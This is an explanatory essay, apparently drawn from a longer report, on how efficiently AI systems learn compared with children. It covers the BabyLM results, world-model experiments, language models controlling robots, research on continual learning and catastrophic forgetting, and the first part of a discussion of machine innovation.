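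Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared us for seeing and moving, but he argues that it had hardly any time to prepare us for mathematics or programming, which people also learn from little practice. This is persuasive against the idea that we are born with knowledge of each subject. It is weaker against the idea that evolution gave us a general bias, such as a tendency to look for objects and causes, which would help with programming as much as with hunting. Either way, building a machine that learns like a child requires a better learning method more than it requires more training data.

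**Children see and touch things.** LeCun has made the calculation for sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}.$$

At three bytes per token, Qwen3's training text is about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, so by this count the child has received as much data as the model.

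Most of those bytes are redundant, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, so the amount of useful information is certainly smaller. Children can also learn language without sight. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in *Language and Experience* (1985) that children blind from birth learned language much as sighted children do, and even used "look" to mean exploring with their hands. They still had touch, hearing and people who answered them, so the finding does not show that words alone would have been enough.

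Neural networks do seem to learn something from small amounts of the right kind of experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between six months and two years old, and on the words spoken around him. Given a noun and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Matching nouns to pictures is a small part of language, but the network learned to do it from about 1% of the child's waking hours.

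**Large models learn quickly from their context.** GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when it can consult its past work, but 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's figures in thezvi. In 2024, Google put a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang into the context of Gemini 1.5. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, yet the model then translated it about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

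*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) examined which part of the book had helped. Nearly all the improvement came from the translated example sentences, and the paper found no evidence that the models used the grammatical explanations effectively. A newer model might do better. Still, learning quickly from examples differs somewhat from learning from a stated rule, which people rely on whenever they read a manual.

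According to this last reply, pre-training is wasteful, but a developer only has to do it once. Every child has to learn from scratch, while a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. The ability to copy a model is irrelevant to whether it learns as well as a child does, but for whether it could take the child's future job, copying may matter more than any other fact about data efficiency.

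### Training on a child's share of text

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The organisers supply text that resembles the language children encounter, including transcribed speech to children, film subtitles and children's books.

One of the tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning entries, which learned by filling in blanks in the text, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The following year's winner, GPT-BERT, combined filling in blanks with predicting the next word. It was right on about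 86% of the pairs when trained on 100 million words and 81% when trained on 10 million.

The same model did much worse on a test of elementary world knowledge, in which it had to choose which of two sentences fits a short situation involving space, objects or people. It scored about 58% when trained on the larger amount of text and 55% when trained on the smaller, while guessing would score 50%. A five-year-old, who has heard fewer than 25 million words, rarely has trouble with such situations. Even a machine, then, seems to need little data to learn grammar, and most of the trillions of words in ordinary training must go toward learning something else.

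Attempts to train models more like children have mostly disappointed. In 2023 many teams gave their models easy text before hard text, with little benefit. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues) reports that in 2024 no entry that learned from pictures as well as words beat the organisers' own baseline models. It also reports that scores rose with the total computing power a team used. Some teams had their models read the same text dozens or hundreds of times, which keeps the amount of text small but takes a lot of computation, and children don't learn this way. The 2025 rules therefore limited entrants to ten passes.

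### Patterns and rules

One proposed cause of poor data efficiency is that models learn surface regularities instead of the rules that produce them. For example, a pupil could get most of an addition exam right by memorising enough patterns, such as that adding a number ending in 7 to one ending in 5 gives a number ending in 2. A pupil who understands carrying needs fewer examples and can also add numbers longer than any in the textbook. Training a network to predict its data rewards both ways of learning equally, as long as the test problems resemble the training problems.

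Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The network produced legal routes almost every time, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that do not exist and flyovers at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets cut its success rate from nearly 100% to 67%, although a driver with a correct mental map could easily have found the few detours needed.

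A second experiment by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, concerned a scientific law. Johannes Kepler showed in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

which also accounts for tides and falling apples. Vafa and Chang's team wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has found anything like Newton's law.

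Researchers generated millions of imaginary solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions became extremely accurate, even for planets in our own solar system. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict a new quantity, the force acting on a planet. A learner that already represented masses and distances in a Newtonian way should have needed only a few examples to predict the other forces correctly, but the network predicted them badly.

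The team also used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the network's predicted forces obeyed. The search returned a different, physically meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. For a comparison learner with direct access to the masses and positions, the search returned Newton's law. The team gave a few force values to general language models too, including OpenAI's o3. Those models also failed to extend the values according to Newton's law, although the law must appear thousands of times in their training data.

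The experiment has several limits:

- The orbit network was tiny by current standards and had read no physics.
- Its training rewarded only correct positions. An ellipse gives correct positions, so the network had no reason to discover force, and a Keplerian model of the world is still a model of the world.
- Further training may fail to bring out something that the network does represent.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tests the second of these directly. They trained similar networks on orbits, but had them predict positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens, and added noise to the earlier positions so that small errors would not build up. With these changes, the networks fitted ellipses. Then they restricted the network to the last few positions. A few neighbouring points are not enough to fit an ellipse, so the network had to use the planet's acceleration,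 and it developed internal quantities that corresponded to Newtonian forces.

So the failure isn't inherent to this type of network. But the researchers already knew the answer when they chose which restriction to impose, and a scientist facing an unknown law wouldn't have that knowledge to guide the choice.

Other small networks have learned rules without that help. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the inner workings of a network trained on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. The network first memorised the examples. After much more training, it switched to a general method that treats the numbers as rotations of a circle, and its errors on new sums almost disappeared.

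These experiments don't settle what happens inside a model thousands of times larger. The nearest evidence is indirect, and it goes against the simplest version of the theory. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra write down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules. Those rules were in its context, where it could check them against each move, and a model may state good rules there while its weights contain mostly patterns. That would fit both the orbit results and the games, though nobody has shown that it is correct.

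### Moravec's paradox and the house cat

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Goldfeder and colleagues give the usual explanation that evolution refined the skills our survival depended on until they felt effortless. Chess feels difficult to us because evolution did not refine our ability to play it.

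A second explanation for the paradox applies to language models, which learn from text and so acquire the knowledge people can put into words. People have written down enormous numbers of chess games, proofs and programs, but hardly anyone has written down how hard to squeeze a crisp without breaking it. Musser notes that some people who lose their language after a brain injury can still do mathematics and play chess, which suggests that people do not depend on words in the way these models do.

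LeCun has long made this point with two comparisons. No robot can match a house cat, which can judge a jump to a shelf it has never seen. And a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving car companies have collected data from many millions of miles of driving. The second comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent some 17 years watching how objects move. LeCun would agree, since he proposes to give machines the equivalent of those years.

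### How a machine could learn a world model from video

LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and Goldfeder and colleagues recommend the same combination of self-supervised learning, in which the data themselves supply the answers, and world models for planning. The simplest way to learn from video would be to predict every pixel of the next frame. But much of a frame is unpredictable and unimportant, like the exact position of each leaf on a tree, and the network would waste its effort there. LeCun's network predicts a summary of the next frame:

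$$s_t = f(x_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{error} = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert.$$

Here $x_t$ is the camera image at time $t$, $f$ is an encoder that turns it into a list of numbers $s_t$, and $g$ predicts the next list from the current one and the robot's action $a_t$. Training adjusts both $f$ and $g$ to reduce the error. The encoder can then discard information about the leaves and keep information about the cup that is about to fall.

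If $f$ gives the same list for every picture, the prediction is always perfect but the summary is useless. Developers prevent this by, for example, taking the target from an older, slowly changing copy of the encoder.

The robot plans from a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate. It encodes the picture, runs $g$ repeatedly to predict the results of many sequences of actions, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, observes the scene again and repeats the process. It doesn't need a demonstration of that particular task.

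Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried this in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The system could pick up and place objects in two laboratories where it had collected no data. It needed impressively little robot video, but the internet video was about sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so this approach has yet to match a child's data efficiency either. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on world models.

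### Language models at the controls

Since September 2026 the fastest progress in robot control has come from the kind of model that LeCun considers a dead end. In 2022 Google's SayCan used a language model only to split a job into steps, such as fetching a rag before wiping up a spill, and left the movements to other software. GPT-6 Astra can also specify the gripper's exact positions, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. How much credit a model deserves depends on the level at which it controls the robot, so *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) varied that level, from direct motor commands upwards.

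The most striking result comes from Ember-0, a test by XDOF, a company that builds data pipelines and tools for training robots (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks, 30 times each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts on average, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Over 480 attempts, that means about 198 successes instead of 94, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

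The model's success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before in this test; 143 earlier attempts to unfold the shirt had failed. Cloth and rope are difficult because they change shape at every touch. The 41% result is better than it sounds, because the robot has no sense of touch and waits about ten seconds for each new decision, during which the arm cannot correct itself.

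Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring data efficiency. A model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. The model practises each of ten tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Successes in 100 attempts |
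|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. These results resemble Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, except that every model walked the robot to its destination.

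The earlier Astra had similar strengths and weaknesses on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks from several universities. It did very well when a task needed "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models did the reverse. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra might have lost its first place if the set had included a couple more precision tasks.

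Precision has since improved. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many benchmarks into one rating. A model that leads a rival by $d$ points has odds of $10^{d/400}$ to 1 of outscoring it on the same test. Language models now rank first and second. On precision tasks, the leader's odds did not measurably improve in the year to August, then rose 21-fold in three months.

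The cause of the jump matters for the question of adaptability. Language models control robots by writing code, so Playground compared their robot ratings with their scores on coding tests. Up to September the two rose together. GPT-6.2 Astra now rates 382 points above what its coding predicts, which corresponds to about nine times the odds, while Gemini 4 Carbon stays close to the older trend. Playground believes developers have started training their models specifically for robots, though it admits public results cannot show this. If Playground is right, the Ember-0 score owes a good deal to that training and is weaker evidence that a model of language transfers to the physical world by itself.

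A better test of transfer is whether a machine can do a task in an unfamiliar home. The engineer Steve Wozniak proposed sending a machine into a random kitchen to make a cup of coffee. Goldfeder and colleagues cite his test as a reminder that people adapt well to places they haven't seen before. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech have tried a similar test with HomeBody, which uses GPT-6 Astra to direct a humanoid robot. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the robot first explores the kitchen with cameras and a laser scanner. The system then builds a digital copy of the room, which serves as its memory. Astra chooses among five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and a laptop calculates the arm movements.

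The robot threw away spoiled milk and found someone's tablets in a drawer without any training data from that kitchen. So far the team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The digital copy is a world model as this section uses the term, but software builds it from measurements of the room, so the robot did not have to learn it in the way LeCun proposes.

The company Figure ran a wider test, in which its humanoid tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had not seen before. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robot completed 56% of the tasks with a network first trained on a large collection of human behaviour, and 9% with an otherwise comparable network that lacked this training. These are Figure's own numbers, and nobody independent has checked them. Epoch AI also sees early evidence that broad pre-training now beats training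 a robot from scratch on each task. Figure's results are consistent with the first two replies to Sutskever and Bach, because a robot, like a child, seems to learn a new task much faster after a lot of other experience.

Playground finds that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's real-robot version, and each completed task still takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Extrapolating the pace since September for another year gives nine in ten tasks completed, at about $12 each, while the pace of the previous two years gives about a quarter of tasks completed. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, especially as most of the improvement came from two models released eight days apart.

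ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that roboticists at their field's main conference in Austin in November were less hopeful about general-purpose machines. One had said the year before that even a perfect robot brain would be only about 20% of the way to any real effect on the world. The remaining work includes fixing hardware problems, such as the motors in HomeBody's fingers, which overheat if it works for long.

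## Continual learning: keeping what is learned after training

In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, everything GPT-6.2 Astra gained from practice was in its notes and code. Without those files, it would have had to start again.

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard, which reflects the same gap. Continual learning would close that gap, but researchers disagree about whether a machine needs it to do a person's job or could manage with good enough files.

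### Why a released model does not learn from its work

The freight insurer's rule that water damage at the port requires a second signature was only in the model's context, so the model had to reread a note to follow the rule in a new session. It could even lose the rule during a long session if the harness summarised the conversation and left the rule out.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. In the usual design for language models, the part that handles the context updates with every new token, the layers that store long-term knowledge never change after training, and no part updates at an intermediate rate.

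### How a second lesson overwrites the first

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works. The trouble is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network learned before. A network with two weights is enough to show it. It has to output 1 if a claim needs a second signature and 0 if not:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

where $x_1 = 1$ for water damage and $x_2 = 1$ for the special port. After each example with correct answer $y$, training changes each weight by

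$$\Delta w_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - \hat{y})\,x_i.$$

Both weights start at zero. The first task is water damage at the port, so $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $y = 1$. One step moves both weights to 0.5, which makes the output correct. The second task is water damage anywhere else, so $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $y = 0$.

| Steps on second task | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output elsewhere (should be 0) | Output at the port (should be 1) |
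|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Many | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network ends up giving correct answers about other places but no clear answer about the port. Weights of 0 and 1 would have solved both tasks, but training on the second task never changes $w_2$ and does not count the error at the port. If training alternates between the two kinds of claim, the weights settle at 0 and 1, so developers usually keep the old data. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) says that the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the network and train a new one from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

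The damage occurs because both tasks use $w_1$. Brains seem to limit such overlap. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. The article says forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the toy networks of more than 35 years ago. That seems right for plain training on new data alone, but how much a model forgets varies greatly with the training method.

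### Networks that gradually stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a network on 1,200 pictures from two categories, such as cats and houses, tested it on 200 others, and then moved on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline in its scores had to come from the network.

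The networks reached up to 88% correct on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a linear network, and at some settings they did worse. A linear network has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions. Varying the design and the training method changed when the decline began but rarely prevented it.

A second experiment used a simulated ant-shaped robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. With PPO, a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback, the robot walked well until the first change and got worse with each later change. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed.

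Inside the failing networks, many units had stopped responding or had become near copies of each other. Dohare and colleagues devised continual backpropagation to prevent this. It trains the network in the usual way, but also keeps a running estimate of how much each unit matters to the next layer:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. Every so often, the algorithm replaces the least useful unit with a new one that has random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not disturb what the network already does. The algorithm does not replace new units for a while, since their usefulness starts at zero.

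In a test where the network had to recognise five more kinds of object at each stage, up to 100, continual backpropagation removed the loss of plasticity entirely by replacing only about one unit in the last hidden layer every 200 updates. With ordinary training, the network ended 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 kinds. Penalising large weights also helped in many tests. Deep linear networks do not lose plasticity, so *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) looks for ways to make more capable networks behave like them during training.

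None of these networks was a language model, because repeating the experiments with one would cost far too much. In a test on handwritten digits, wider networks lost less plasticity, though even the widest lost some. Dohare and colleagues also found that the problem may not appear over a small number of tasks, so a company that updated its model only occasionally might never encounter it.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a co-author and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The 2024 experiments do not establish that, because the ImageNet test scored the network only on the current pair, and in the test with 100 kinds of object the network kept training on the old ones.

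### A model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to improve a language model's training material by having the model write it. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. SEAL trains the model on the passage and the list, then tests the model with questions about the passage without showing it. Lists that lead to better answers become examples of how to write later ones, so the model gradually gets better at writing its own training material.

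The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5, a model with seven billion weights, answered correctly without the passage in front of it.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's first attempts at notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

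Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, so nearly the whole gain came from rewriting it. But Zweiger and colleagues deliberately chose passages that the model understands fully when they are in its context. For this model, having the passage in context therefore still worked far better than training on it, even with the rewriting.

They also tested SEAL on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, using a model with one billion weights that chose how to vary the examples and how long to train on them. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts on eight puzzles, which were selected because this model could solve them with the right settings. Mint incorrectly reports this as solving over 70% of the test set. The model solved none of the puzzles without training, and settings that people had tuned worked every time.

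When the model studied one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though it never lost everything. *STABLE* (2025) identifies the lack of any check on new updates as a key limitation of SEAL. It adds a gate that measures how much each update would harm earlier knowledge, then weakens or rejects the most harmful ones. This helps the model keep what it has learned, but it also prevents some new learning.

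SEAL is slow as well. Testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and evaluating a whole model. A round of 50 passages with five sets of notes each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.

### Layers that change at different speeds

Google's Nested Learning tries to fill the space between a context that changes with every token and weights that never change. Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope, in which the output $o_t$ of one part of the network passes through a series of memory blocks:

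$$y_t = M_k(\cdots M_2(M_1(o_t))).$$

The blocks update at different rates. One might change every few hundred tokens and another every few hundred thousand. A fast block adapts quickly but also forgets quickly, and a slower block can restore part of what was lost because it retains information longer. Another part of Hope learns how to change its own weights in response to its input. Developers can initialize the blocks with weights from an ordinary trained model instead of starting from scratch.

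In one test, Hope sorted text into categories while new categories kept arriving. It was more accurate than both in-context learning and other continual-learning methods on all three datasets, one of which consisted of questions from bank customers. This is among the better evidence that changing a model's weights can work better than keeping examples in its context, although sorting questions is much simpler than answering them.

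Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, hope to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Complete avoidance is hard to reconcile with their theory, which treats learning as compression. A network with a fixed number of weights cannot retain everything from unlimited experience.

### Tests of learning on the job

A test of learning on the job has to separate what a system learned during the test from what it could already do at the start. If a model scores 90 on both its first and last assignments, the scores give no evidence that it learned anything. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduced a gain measure for this purpose and tested leading models on sequences of tasks in fields such as software engineering, database queries and epidemic forecasting.

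The models often gave too much weight to the latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned from earlier tasks. Software built to manage memory did worse than leaving the earlier material in the context, which suggests that today's memory systems discard or fail to retrieve information the model needs.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) resembles professional work more closely. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which come from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks.

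These figures are weaker evidence about learning than they look. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing any level it reached would finish

$$0.75^5 \approx 24\%$$

of the tasks and clear about 46% of the levels, almost exactly the published results. So they are what one would expect from a fairly capable system that gained nothing from experience. They are equally compatible with a system that did learn, if the later levels were harder. A second run in which the system lost its records after every level would help to tell these apart.

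*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests continual learning on research tasks. An agent writes and runs code for a series of machine-learning problems, and the researchers measure how what it kept from earlier problems affects its starting point, what it tries and how well it does. Measuring the first two separately is useful because a saved note can improve an agent's starting point without making it better at exploring.

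### Patel's argument about jobs

In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), host Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and he rated the models five out of ten at such work. He still hired human editors, who had become extremely good by noticing many small things about his audience and taste, whereas he had no way to make a model improve over months.

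Patel compares the way users instruct models to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. Each student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher then sends her away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has also never played. None of the students learns to play, no matter how good the notes become.

Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he wrote essays with one, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs of correction, but that understanding disappeared when the session ended. Summaries did not preserve enough of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken hard work to find, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032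 an AI would learn any white-collar job as well and as quickly as a person.

His examples concern models from mid-2025, and later models may well tidy transcripts better. His complaint would still stand because it is about improvement over time, and a model that starts at nine out of ten could still be no better six months later.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the diagnosis in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast post. He pointed out that the models of the time could not program as well as a person given only three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to matter much. He said they failed because they were confused or poor at carrying out plans. He also thought a little extra training would fix their failures at Patel's own podcast tasks, and that companies had not made such training easy to do.

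### Would a long enough context do?

Patel raises an objection to his own view in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often take six months to become worth their salary. If a model's context could hold six months of experience, its weights might not need to change.

The sizes involved are not absurd. Suppose a clerk reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day. In 125 working days, at 0.7 words per token, that makes

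$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 125}{0.7} \approx 9 \text{ million tokens},$$

or nine times the window of Claude Fable 5.2. Video and the model's own reasoning would add a great deal, but for office work in text the required growth is not enormous. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores when software preserved a model's reasoning also shows how much a fuller record can help.

Patel answers that a record cannot keep growing for ever with every day and every user. He adds that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. A clerk who remembers why 20 claims went wrong may come to see what they have in common, while someone with perfect transcripts of all 20 has to look for it each time. A model can also look for it and could write down what it finds, but nobody has settled whether that works as well as learning that changes the brain.

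He also suspects that long contexts work less well than their size implies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told him that performance may degrade when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general argument against fixed models. Their big world hypothesis holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating that approximation. "All learning is continual," Sutton told Sequoia Capital. He regards this as the ordinary view and thinks AI researchers have recently abandoned it. He and Javed have a stake in the argument, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

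*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that a limited agent makes the best use of its capacity by continually adapting instead of settling on one solution. For example, a delivery rider who can remember only 100 of a city's 10,000 streets would choose the busiest if she had to choose once and for all. But she will do better if she learns the streets of whichever district she works in that week and forgets the others, even if the city never changes.

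The rider could also carry a map. Similarly, a language model with a search engine and a folder of notes can fetch what this week's work requires and discard it afterwards. The hypothesis is therefore a good argument against a system in which nothing changes, but a weaker one against fixed weights. To make a strong case against fixed weights, Sutton and Javed need a skill that a system cannot look up, such as playing the saxophone or perhaps the clerk's feel for which invoices look wrong.

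### Frequent retraining and the products on sale

Fixed models become outdated. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 pairs of models and datasets. Developers usually respond by training a new version on a schedule or when accuracy falls. Snowflake, which sells data software, distinguishes this from continual learning, in which one model keeps learning and has to retain what it learned before.

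Developers could retrain models so often that the result resembles continual learning. In a reply to Patel, Kokotajlo described developers adding a round of training every week and then every day, including more and more data from real work. He gave a 50% chance that AI will learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, mainly because he expects AI to speed up AI research before then.

Amodei said in 2025 that continual learning might not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. With five weeks of 2026 left, no leading developer appears to sell a model whose weights update as customers use it. Mint's columnist thinks such models are inevitable, and warns that regulators who judge a model by its size or training computation would then underestimate small models that had learned a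 lot since release.

Some products already use the name. In January 2026, Datawizz, a company that helps businesses build specialised models, launched "Continuous Learning" (Datawizz, 2026). It turns users' corrections and reopened support tickets into training data, and checks each new version before release. The company describes the feature as "not always-on". According to a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel predicted in December 2025 that the big laboratories would soon release something they called continual learning, but that continual learning like a human's might take another five to ten years.

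### What would separate the two views

To test these explanations, the insurer could give a new clerk and a model the same claims for six months and compare their performance in the first week and the last. If Patel is right, the model may lead at first, but the clerk will catch up and pass it as she gains experience. If Greenblatt's diagnosis still holds, the model will already be behind on the harder claims in the first week. If notes and long contexts are enough, the model should improve about as fast as the clerk.

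The result would be more informative with a third participant, a copy of the model that also trains on each day's corrections. If this copy beat the one with notes, but only on judgements that are hard to put into words, such as spotting a suspicious invoice, that would support Patel and Sutton. The evidence so far is mixed and comes from shorter, simpler tests. Hope did better by changing its weights, while Qwen2.5 benefited far more from having a passage in its context than from training on one. Asawa and colleagues' finding fits both views, because plain context worked best but the models still failed to reuse much of what was in it.

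Patel points out that if learning in the weights works, a company could combine what all the copies of a model learn, giving machines an advantage that no employee has. One system would in effect be learning every job at once, and he thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence without further improvement in its algorithms. Greenblatt replies that this would be slower if learning from each example took a lot of computation. The lessons might also interfere with one another, as they did when SEAL's model was trained on passages in sequence. Customers would also have to agree to the pooling, and a law firm is unlikely to agree if a rival uses the same model.

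## Innovation: producing ideas that the training data does not contain

Innovation here means producing an idea, method or artefact that is useful and absent from what the system was given. A company that pooled what all the copies of its model learned would have a vast store of lessons, but most would already be in a manual or known to an employee or customer. The freight insurer's clerk went further when she rewrote the badly worded question on the claims form. In 2023 people argued about whether language models could innovate at all, but by the end of 2026 they were arguing about hundreds of mathematical proofs, including some that nobody fully understands.

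### New to the maker or new to the world

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden drew the standard distinction between psychologically new ideas, which are new to the person who has them, and historically new ideas, which nobody has had before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is creative in the psychological sense, although Greek geometers knew this more than 2,000 years ago.

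For a language model, it is easier to show that an idea is historically new than that it was new to the model. Checking the latter directly would mean searching trillions of tokens of training text, but if nobody had the idea before, the training text cannot have contained it. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from open problems in mathematics, where specialists know fairly well what people have proved.

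Boden also described three ways of arriving at a new idea:

- **Combination** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, such as picturing an atom as a tiny solar system.
- **Exploration** finds out what a set of rules allows. A chess player who discovers a new opening has explored the rules of chess.
- **Transformation** changes a rule, which makes new ideas possible. Nineteenth-century mathematicians created new geometries by dropping Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

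Transformation has the most prestige, but it isn't sharply separate from the other kinds of innovation. Someone who drops one rule usually keeps most of the others and borrows the replacement from elsewhere.

### Language models as a cultural technology

The psychologist Alison Gopnik sees language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that gives people access to what others have found out. She thinks it is a mistake to treat them as individuals and ask how intelligent they are. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) contrasts passing on knowledge with seeking truth, which means testing ideas against the world and revising them. Children copy adults, sometimes including pointless steps, but they also experiment. In this view, training a network to predict text does not train it to find out what the world is like.

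They accept that imitation can produce some novelty. For example, anyone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They call this interpolation and reserve "innovation" for conclusions that go beyond what people have already learned.

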